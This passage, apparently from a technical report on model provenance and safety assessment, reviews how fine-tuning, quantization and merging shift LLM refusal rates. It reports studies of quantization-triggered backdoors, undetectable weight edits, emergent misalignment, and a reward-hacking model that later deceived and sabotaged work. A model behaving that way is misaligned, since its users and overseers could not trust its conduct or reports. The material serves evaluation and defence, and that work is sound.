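A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids both. The developer publishes cryptographic commitments to the data and the model, then a proof that the stated training procedure produced that model from that data. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes one such system, Kaizen. Checking a proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take 104 days, and a language model with 7 billion weights is 700 times larger. Newer systems may be much faster, but they would have to be several orders of magnitude faster than Kaizen to be practical for ordinary fine-tunes.

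Secure hardware adds far less computing time. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. F1's developer could use one to show that a particular training program turned B into F1, while keeping the medical data private. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found that using this protection slowed most queries to language models by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all. Most of the delay came from moving data in and out of the graphics processor, so the slowdown could be greater for training spread over many processors.

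The reader has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. This is a weakness for model training, because the person with the strongest motive to forge a statement may own the machine and have physical access to it.

### Whether a faithful rebuild says anything about safety

Proving how a file was made doesn't show that the model works, because people can follow a bad recipe faithfully. Patodiya's study tested 305 versions of code-writing models in the official Ollama library on 164 short programming tasks and found seven that solved at most six. Patodiya rebuilt five of these seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched. The five files were exact, uncorrupted quantizations, but they all scored zero on the tasks.

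Four of them were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Adding calibration data and changing nothing else raised three of those from zero solved tasks to between 76 and 113. The same recipe without calibration had worked on the 1.5-billion-weight model in the same family. So rebuilding the file exactly, and knowing that the recipe had worked on a closely related model, would still have been poor evidence that the file worked at all.

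A rebuild also can't detect a problem that was already in the source. Liu and Tsai discuss attacks in which someone prepares full-precision weights that behave normally until another person quantizes them. The person who quantizes them does nothing wrong, and every correct rebuild produces the same harmful file.

The objection is therefore correct that only testing can support the premise that the tested property survives the change. But a rebuild makes the premises about descent and about what changed nearly certain, which makes testing more useful.

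If a rebuilt model has to match the uploaded file bit for bit, even a single edit will be exposed. When honest rebuilds can differ from one another, an assessor has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a dishonest uploader can hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai estimated that about two million small random edits could pass unnoticed in a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights. They also found that carefully chosen edits could change particular answers while escaping every statistical check they tried.

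Checking only a sample of the file is a tempting shortcut, but it works badly against small edits. If someone has altered m of a file's N blocks and an assessor rebuilds k blocks at random, the chance of catching at least one altered block is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4.3 million blocks, ten of them altered, the assessor has to rebuild about 26% of the file for a 95% chance of success. With one altered block, the figure is 95% of the file.

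Rebuilding also helps find the cause of a failure. In an earlier version of the study, Patodiya compared the broken files with another uploader's calibrated versions and concluded that Ollama's conversions were defective. The exact rebuild showed that the recipe was at fault. If the conversions had been defective, Ollama would only have needed to replace its own files. A bad recipe affects every file made the same way from the same weights, including the copies of the Phi-3.5 file on Hugging Face.

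Exact reproducibility could also reduce the amount of testing. If everyone who quantized a given model used the same pinned recipe, they would all upload the same tensors, and one safety test would cover every copy run with the same template and settings. Differences in compilers and undocumented mixtures now produce many slightly different models instead of one, and each needs its own evidence.

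## What fine-tuning does to safety results

Complete records for the small family would let anyone confirm that F1 is B plus a known fine-tuning on medical questions, but an assessor would still have to decide whether B's refusal rate is a good guide to F1's. Often it isn't, even when the training data contain nothing harmful, and there is no reliable way yet to tell from a record which fine-tuned models' refusal rates have changed.

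### Harmless data and weaker refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) tested the effect of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose collections of instructions and answers. Both models gave more harmful responses on average after fine-tuning.

Later experiments found the same effect in other models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the same two datasets, and all four resulting models became substantially more likely to fulfil harmful requests. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that even training meant to protect Gemma-2-2B against jailbreaks raised its harm score from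 5.0 to about 20.

A developer who checks only that a fine-tuned model still works can miss a loss of safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Kimi-Audio, a speech model, on harmless data raised the success rate of harmful requests by 53 points, while the model's score on a reasoning test fell by only 5.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether further training reduces safety regardless of its content. When they kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the model itself had written, the loss of safety was much smaller. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from what is new to the model in the data.

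More recent work shows the effect is not universal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless datasets. On average, only the smallest model gave more harmful answers after training than before. The two models with 8 billion weights ended about where they began. Qwen3-4B generally improved, and its share of harmful answers fell from 27% to 8.5% after training on school mathematics.

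### An audit of public fine-tunes

Most of these studies tested the researchers' own fine-tunes, but *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested ones that other people had published on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi used 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total. They developed a safety patch with some of the prompts and scored the models on the rest, about 40% of the total. They compared each model with its family's instruct model, which the original developer had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

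The table gives their results for two families of small models. Changes are in points out of 100, and a negative number means a worse score than the instruct model's. The acceptance score measures how often a model answers harmless requests that it might mistake for harmful ones. Weight distance is the size of the change in one middle layer's weights, as a percentage of the size of the instruct model's weights in that layer.

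| Model | Purpose | Weight distance | Change in safety | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Original model, before instruction training | 18.3% | −17.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, trained on content-safety data | 18.3% | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | 1.3% | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Programming | 18.3% | −3.1 | +12.6 |
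| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | 3.8% | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | 3.4% | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Generating API calls | 0.9% | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | 2.4% | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | 1.9% | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Trained on harmful answers | 0.2% | −2.7 | −18.6 |
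| DynaGuard-1.7B | Enforcing safety rules | 1.3% | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | 0.1% | +18.5 | −29.7 |

In the Llama family, safety fell by 4.9 points on average, with individual models between 17.5 points worse and 6.2 points better. The Qwen family had no average loss, largely because one big loss and one big gain cancelled out. A prediction that every model would score the same as its instruct model would have been off by an average of 6.4 points for Llama and 8.8 for Qwen.

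A higher safety score isn't always an improvement. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 points on safety but lost almost 30 on acceptance, so it seems to refuse more requests of every kind.

The averages do not describe the hub as a whole, because Han and Takahashi picked the models by hand, favouring well-documented ones, and deliberately included some that people had made unsafe. The worst result in the Llama family comes from the original Llama-3.2-1B, which never had instruction training and is not a fine-tune of the instruct model. Without it, the average loss falls to 3.1 points.

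Two more models may have the wrong parent in this comparison. Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct are exactly as far from the instruct model as the original Llama is, at 18.3%, while the other five are within 4%. Their makers most likely started from the original Llama. If so, Aegis-SFT-DPO gained 3.3 points of safety over its real parent instead of losing 14.2, and code-instruct gained 14.4.

The remaining five models lost only 0.9 points on average, and assuming they scored the same as their parents would have been wrong by 3.4 points instead of 6.4. This is an inference from one layer and very few models. Still, Ritch found eight Qwen models whose uploaders had apparently also confused an instruct model with its base, so this mistake may be a common reason why parents' scores are poor predictors of their derivatives' scores.

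Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives of each of two larger models. Average safety scores rose by 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 2.3 for Qwen3.5-27B, even though both groups included models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. However, all four instruct models in the audit started with safety scores of only 55 to 65. A parent that refuses almost every harmful request has more room for its score to drop, so these results are weak evidence about how its fine-tunes would score.

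### How much scores move by themselves

A change of five points is hard to interpret because repeating the same training recipe can produce a bigger difference. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one run of Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another 82%.

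Repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores, because the software chooses each word partly at random. Scores generally varied more for fine-tunes than for their parent models. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, made the Llama fine-tunes more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

Sample size also limits how small a change a test can reliably detect. Fraser and colleagues used a benchmark of 440 prompts. If the prompts behave like independent samples, testing two models on all 440 gives about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% with the same probability would take almost 1,600 prompts per model.

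The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model safer. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the model was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

Most studies also rely on another AI model to judge the answers, and these judges make mistakes. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, it began to answer harmful requests with single letters. Their judge, Llama Guard, flagged many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. It rated 48.7% of answers from the most accurate fine-tuned version as harmful, compared with 27.0% for the original model, although the real problem was that the model could no longer hold a conversation. Han and Takahashi used the majority verdict of three judges, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of the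 roughly 276,000 answers checked.

The two studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model complied with a harmful request, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted how often the answer itself was harmful. A model can comply with a request for insults by producing something mild. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions.

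An assessor comparing F1 with B should therefore test both with the same prompts, judge and settings, preferably several times. A difference between F1's new score and an old one on B's model card could easily have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.

### Which data do the damage, and which refusals survive

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless data damage safety most when they train a model to answer requests it used to refuse. Ordinary harmless data did comparatively little damage. On this account, the subject of a dataset matters less than how the parent model would have responded to its prompts.

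Fine-tuning also weakens safety somewhat more when the new data resembles the original safety training data. Developers rarely publish that safety data, so Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, did their own safety training on Llama-2-7B. They trained one version on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to a later fine-tuning dataset, and another on the 5,000 least similar. Both started with harmfulness scores of about 7%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the score was 44.7% for the high-similarity version and 39.7% for the other. The five-point difference was small compared with the rise of more than 30 points in both versions.

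The way a model phrases its refusals may affect whether they survive further training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its responses to harmful requests with the same few words. They argue that later training easily overwrites stock refusals because these refusals have little connection to the specific request.

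In one experiment, researchers trained some models to give stock refusals and others to explain what was wrong with each request, then fine-tuned them all further. Mistral-7B's rate of harmful responses rose from 23.9% to 86.5% with stock refusals and from 10.5% to 70.1% with explanations. Explaining was safer both before and after the further fine-tuning, but most of the protection still disappeared. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose slightly more for the models that explained their refusals (30 points compared with 26), but they still ended up safer because they had started with a lower rate.

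### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by giving malicious advice or claiming that AI should enslave humans.

The broader misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A record that described the data only as "insecure code" would not distinguish these examples from the ones that caused misalignment. The misaligned models also behaved differently from jailbroken ones, which comply with harmful requests, so a refusal rate is a poor test for this misalignment.

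A small change to the weights can cause emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues produced it by training a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind there is, and in another experiment produced it in a model with only 0.5 billion weights. One of their training sets was bad medical advice. If the company that made F1 had trained it on unreliable medical answers, the model might also misbehave outside medicine.

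Chat tests can miss the problem even when they cover more than refusals. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, then behaved deceptively and sabotaged work in other settings. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat tests, but some of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent.

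All three studies show that an assessor cannot choose tests for a fine-tune based only on the subject of its training data. They do not show how common the effect is among public fine-tunes, because they were designed to produce or investigate it.

### Which recorded facts predict the change

Whether the developer trained an adapter or the whole model seems to make little difference. In the Gemma experiment, the harm score was 21.6 with an adapter and 19.8 with full fine-tuning.

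Longer training also does not consistently make a model more or less safe. Qi and colleagues found slightly less harm after five passes through the data than after one, while Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, generally found more harm with longer training. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, safety usually worsened over the first two passes and then recovered.

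Safety can also fall suddenly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and measured how far its weights moved in a "danger direction". They found this direction, V, by training a copy of the model on harmful data and subtracting the original weights. If θ₀ is the list of weights at the start and θₜ the list after t steps, the movement is

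p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V⟩ / ‖V‖.

As p rose from 0 to 6, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly in that direction. A developer who tested the model early and kept training could have badly overestimated the final model's safety.

Total distance ignores direction, which may be why it predicts so little. In the audit, Sushi-Coder moved 1.9% and its safety score fell 13.5 points, while Vikhr-Instruct moved 2.4% and its score rose 6.2. Han and Takahashi also compared the internal direction associated with refusal before and after fine-tuning. The change was only weakly related to the average loss across their four scores, which cover safety, cyber misuse, acceptance and general ability. They concluded that such measurements should not be used to decide which models to deploy.

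More detailed measurements can work when the type of training is known. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Paul could tell what an adapter had been trained to do from the shape and direction of its weight changes, but not from their size. A risk score based on these features had a correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance across 24 adapters. The score failed completely on adapters made by a different method. Those adapters had stopped the model from producing coherent text, but all of them scored as healthier than every harmful adapter of the type the score was built to detect.

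The training data are the most informative of these facts, but a dataset's name is not enough. Two models in Han and Takahashi's audit were trained on the same collection of harmful answers, yet the average of the four scores fell by 6.1 points for the one based on Qwen3-1.7B and by 17.5 points for the one based on Llama-3.1-8B. An assessor with the data could run the parent model on the training prompts and count how many it refuses, which would be more useful than knowing the dataset's name.

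None of these facts predicts the change well enough to replace a new refusal test for a widely used fine-tune, but they are useful for deciding which models to test first. Good candidates include models whose parentage is doubtful, those trained on harmful or unreliable answers, and those trained to answer requests their parents refused. A test of a few hundred prompts takes little computing, so running it is usually easier than gathering enough evidence to predict its result.

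Predicting results would save much more effort on expensive tests, such as those that need biology experts. But the studies above mostly measured refusals and harmful answers, so they give little evidence about whether limits on dangerous capabilities survive ordinary fine-tuning. Tampering evaluations remain better evidence for that.

### Fine-tuning that preserves safety

Developers can also try to prevent the change. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of refusals as a form of forgetting and borrow methods from continual learning, a field that studies how models can learn new tasks without losing old ones. Their most successful method stores a set of harmful prompts x together with z, the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word. During fine-tuning, it minimizes

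L_new + λ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where L_new is the error on the new data, f(x) is the current model's scores for the stored prompt, and λ controls how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Across three tasks and three model families, the continual-learning methods consistently left models less vulnerable to harmful requests than ordinary fine-tuning did.

A less vulnerable model can still change under fine-tuning, and the benefit depends on the data. When Hsiung and colleagues used all of their safety examples, their model started with a harmfulness score of 3.3%. Fine-tuning raised it to 32.3% with Alpaca and 29.7% with SAMSum, a collection of summarized conversations. When they repeated the fine-tuning with safety examples making up about 3% of the data, the score was 2.7% with SAMSum but 21.7% with Alpaca. A second defence, which also teaches the model a hidden trigger for safe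 behaviour, held the Alpaca score to 3.7%.

The benefit also depends on the model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts an adapter's changes to fit directions associated with safety. It generally made the Llama models safer but less accurate. When they trained Qwen3-8B on science questions, 9.7% of answers from the most accurate version with SafeLoRA were harmful, compared with 5.7% from the most accurate version without it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that a defence's success depends on both the model's architecture and its earlier safety training.

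A note in F1's record that its developer used such a defence is therefore not enough to assume that F1 keeps B's refusal rate. The evidence would be much better if someone had already tested the same defence on B with several similar datasets and reported the largest drop in refusal rate. Those tests would need different prompts from the ones used in the defence, since a model trained to repeat its old answers to particular prompts may still fail on others. Even a successful defence of this kind protects only the behaviour that its safety examples cover, and a model can keep refusing harmful requests while becoming deceptive when acting as an agent.

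## What quantization and merging do to safety results

Users often treat a quantized model as equivalent to the original, which is roughly right for refusal and bias scores at 8 bits. At 4 bits, some versions stay within a few points of the original's refusal rate and others lose most of it, and the number of bits and a general quality score don't reliably predict which. Merging can pass on a parent's misbehaviour or restore lost refusals, and the merged model can score outside the range of its parents' scores.

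### Average scores after quantization

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The versions included several GGUF formats and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to choose how to round the weights. Kadadekar measured how often each version refused harmful requests and how good its ordinary answers were. In the table, a hidden loss means that refusals fell by at least 10 points while quality fell by no more than 2.

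| Format | Versions tested | Hidden losses | Largest change in refusal rate, by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF, 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

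The counts of hidden losses use a separate refusal measure, which fell even more, by up to 68 points for a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B. That version's quality score rose by 8 points, which is odd for a compressed model and suggests that the score measures quality poorly.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found much smaller changes with the same two methods in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights. On two sets of harmful English prompts, AWQ and GPTQ raised the share of harmful answers by at most 2.9 points. Model size can explain only part of the disagreement, because Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of Mistral-7B lost 16 and 12 points.

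Al Hakim and colleagues found larger changes outside English. The share of harmful Arabic prompts answered safely fell from 31.9% for the original Llama-3.1-8B to 15.3% for its GPTQ version, while in English it fell from 83.3% to 78.7%. Some of the Arabic drop may come from nonsensical answers rather than harmful ones, because the test has a separate category for irrelevant answers. This GPTQ file was clearly damaged, since its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from the original's 76.5% to 34.7%.

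No 4-bit method is safest for every model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared AWQ with another method, QUIK. For Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ lowered the share of safe answers by 3.6 points and QUIK left it almost unchanged. For Mistral-7B, AWQ lowered it by 1.7 points and QUIK by 8.4. All four of their 2-bit versions gave a smaller share of safe answers, with drops of 4 to 15 points.

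A parent model's safety score is still useful for choosing between models. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that five full-precision models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests. The difference between the highest and lowest rates was larger than any change that quantization caused. Meditron-7B, a medical model without instruction training, had the lowest rate, and 4-bit quantization reduced it to 7.3%.

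### Two 4-bit shifts in opposite directions

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) examined three small chat models. In one test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer to a harmful request and checked whether the model continued it. Qwen2.5-3B did so for 18.0% of requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to an AI judge. Based on Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33. The 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

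The second test used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own answer. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, while neither Qwen model changed significantly. The 4-bit Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

These results come from the default 4-bit format of one conversion program. An AWQ version reproduced the Qwen shift but not the Llama one, and Q4_K_M, the common GGUF format, produced neither. Kaya's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B kept its resistance to jailbreaks, but in Kadadekar's AWQ version of the same model, the refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell by 22.7 points. The prompts differ, and the calibration text may differ too, so a record that gives only the model and "AWQ" is not enough to predict the result.

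### Answers that change while the average stays the same

The average can stay stable even when many answers change. At 8 bits, the average did not shift significantly for any of Kaya's three models in the first test, but the judge's verdict changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts. Changes in one direction cancelled those in the other. The wording changed far more often, and only 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers were identical to the original model's.

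Small changes accumulate because a model generates one token at a time, and each token affects all later ones. If rounding has a 2% chance of changing each token, the chance that all 128 tokens stay the same is 0.98¹²⁸, or about 8%.

In bias tests, changes in individual answers can also cancel out in the overall score. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested five quantized versions of each of ten models. On some datasets, 13% to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the overall score. The 21% figure comes from conversations scored by an AI classifier, which over-reported changes on some other datasets. The 8-bit versions significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias measures, while the 4-bit methods changed 9% to 13%.

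Some changes in bias cancelled out across groups of people rather than within them, so someone who looked only at the overall score could miss them. Averaged over the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%.

A quantized version can therefore keep the original model's average refusal rate but respond differently to a particular prompt. Suppose B's developer found twenty dangerous prompts and trained B to refuse all of them. An 8-bit copy may have the same refusal rate as B and still answer one of the twenty.

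### Why small rounding errors matter

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, explain which decisions are likely to change. They studied reward models, which score other models' answers and are often used in training. Let m be the difference between a model's scores for two answers, so that its sign decides which answer wins. If quantization adds random noise with standard deviation σ to that difference, the decision flips with probability

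Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of σ flips about 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ about 2%.

The formula somewhat overestimated the overall flip rate for all 30 combinations of reward model and method in their main test, but it badly underestimated the rate for one chat model used as a judge. The formula also helps explain why small models are more fragile. With one 4-bit method, 24.9% of decisions by a reward model with 0.6 billion weights were within 2σ of flipping, compared with 7.0% for one with 8 billion. But Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models on bias.

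Shewale and colleagues did not measure refusals, but the same reasoning probably applies, because refusing a request is also a choice between alternatives. If so, B's narrow refusals are more likely to change than its firm ones.

Rounding errors can also be large compared with the changes made by fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir's 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, which implies an error about 6% as large as the weights themselves. Most of the fine-tunes in Han and Takahashi's audit changed the measured layer by less than 4%. Quantization still doesn't usually erase a fine-tune, because most of the rounding error points in directions that hardly affect what the model learned from fine-tuning.

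But the part that does affect it need not cancel out. Let m now be the model's preference for refusing over complying, E the rounding error and g the gradient of m, which shows how each weight affects that preference. For small errors,

m(W + E) ≈ m(W) + ⟨g, E⟩.

E is the same for every prompt. If g is also similar for many harmful prompts, E shifts refusal in the same direction on all of them, and the average refusal rate changes. In that case, reversing the sign of E should reverse the change, doubling E should roughly double it, and random errors of the same size should raise the rate in some cases and lower it in others.

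Kaya's controls broadly fit this account. Six random errors, each as large as the real one, changed compliance by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Scaling the real error by factors from −1 (its mirror image) to 2 changed behaviour almost in proportion, though the shifts at −1 were not significant. At half the real error, Llama's compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points but its ability to predict text barely changed, so a developer who checked only text prediction would have missed the shift.

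### Untrusted full-precision weights

The changes described so far are accidental, but researchers, beginning with Egashira and colleagues in 2024, have also deliberately built models that look harmless at full precision and misbehave once quantized. If an untrusted uploader supplied the weights, a clean test of the full-precision model therefore doesn't show that its quantized versions are safe.

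In the small family, a stranger made M, so a clean safety result for M would not show that Q is safe. Testing Q directly provides better evidence, though it could still miss a backdoor.

### Retesting a quantized model

The retest should use the exact file that people will run, identified by its tensor digest, with its usual chat template. As with a fine-tune, the tester runs the original with the same prompts and judge, then counts the verdicts that changed in each direction. An 8-bit version of the same model is a useful control because it shows how many verdicts change when the average should stay the same. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, by Zhuang, Li and Fan, gives a formula for how many prompts a test needs. Under that formula, about 560 prompts are usually enough to detect a five-point shift if 18% of verdicts change, as they did for Qwen2.5-3B at 4 bits.

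The prompts should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful, in every language the users speak. A tester who used only plain harmful requests could have missed the change in Llama's response to jailbreaks, and one who left out the harmless requests might have mistaken that change for an improvement.

The tester also has to separate harmful answers from broken ones. When Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, the model produced only invalid or irrelevant text, and automatic classifiers marked all of it as harmful. In Kharinaev and colleagues' study, human raters judged the share of safe answers to be 11.8 percentage points lower for a 2-bit Llama than for the original. Unsafe answers accounted for about half of that drop, and gibberish and repetition accounted for nearly all the rest.

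If there is no time to retest, an 8-bit version of a trusted model is the safest to accept based on the parent model's safety evidence. Q4_K_M versions have a fairly good record so far, but only on small models.

### One unsafe parent

Each parent's changes have some influence on every answer a merged model gives, so a fault in one parent can carry over to the merged model. Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular merging methods in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) and found that the methods passed on misalignment along with expertise. Someone who merges in a model for its medical knowledge may also get its willingness to answer dangerous questions.

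A merge with an unsafe parent can still be safe. The result depends on the merge factors, how strongly the other parent refuses harmful requests, and whether the two sets of changes reinforce each other. An unsafe parent is a good reason to test the merge, as is a defect in any other ancestor.

### Merging as a repair

The same arithmetic can restore refusals that fine-tuning weakened. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, simply averaged a fine-tuned model with the model it came from:

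W = (1 − λ)B + λF1 = B + λ(F1 − B).

Merging a fine-tuned model with the original at λ = 0.7, for example, keeps 70% of every change fine-tuning made. Fine-tuning models from three families on reasoning, medical conversations, programming and tool use made every model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Merging often brought compliance back near its original level, while performance on the new task stayed the same or improved. This suggests that a model can often learn the task with a smaller change to its weights than ordinary fine-tuning makes.

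*SafeMERGE* uses a third model, trained on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and merges only selected layers. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, first subtract the weights of a model without safety training from those of its aligned version. The difference, V, represents what alignment changed in each layer. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to a layer, they compute

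ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.

A low ρ means that a layer's changes point mostly away from the directions that alignment used. If ρ is below a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.8, the method mixes that layer's changes with those of the safety-trained model.

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to one set of prompts after fine-tuning on school mathematics. "Merged with original" is Djuhera and colleagues' version of the simple method by Farn and colleagues.

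| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Merged with original | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0 | 27.8 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 25.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE left three of the four models safer than the originals, presumably because it added new safety training. None lost more than half a point of mathematical accuracy. Selecting layers by the size of the change instead of its direction reduced Llama-3.1's accuracy from 78.2% to 42.1%, and 17.4% of its answers were still harmful. This is more evidence that the distance between two models is a poor guide to their safety.

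These are good results for models that lost refusals by accident. Farn and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they warn that the merge may inherit any unsafe behaviour still present in the original model. A repair merge in a model's record is therefore a reason to expect a better refusal rate, but someone still has to measure that rate.

### Why the parents' scores do not limit the merge's score

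If B's fine-tunes F1 and F2 give harmful answers to 5% and 10% of prompts, their merge M can have a rate outside that range, even in the simplest case.

Suppose a model refuses a prompt when its margin m is positive, and M's margin is the average of its parents' margins. On one prompt F1 has a margin of +1 and F2 has −3, so M has −1 and complies. On another prompt the margins are reversed and M complies again, even though each parent refuses one of the two prompts. If the margins were +3 and −1 instead, M would refuse both. The average of two margins can be negative only if at least one of them is, so in this simple case M's share of harmful answers can't exceed the sum of its parents' shares, which is 15% here.

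Real networks don't average margins exactly, so even that limit can fail. In the toy network described earlier, both parents passed every test, but their merge failed.

In the merges measured so far, harmfulness has stayed within or close to the range between the two models merged. Djuhera and colleagues report 16 comparisons in which the simple method apparently merged a fine-tune with its original model. The merge's harmfulness was between the two in 12 cases, below both in three and above both in one. The furthest it fell outside the range was 1.3 points, which could easily be noise. But a fine-tune and its original differ by only one set of changes, so this is an easier case than merging two separate fine-tunes.

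M might even be safer than F1. It keeps half of F1's changes and half of F2's, and Li and colleagues found that the changes in different fine-tunes are usually almost perpendicular. If F1's and F2's changes are also nearly perpendicular and equally large, M is only about 71% as far from B as either parent is. Some of the refusals F1 lost may return, as they did in the repair experiments, unless F2's changes weaken the same refusals.

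### Retesting a merge

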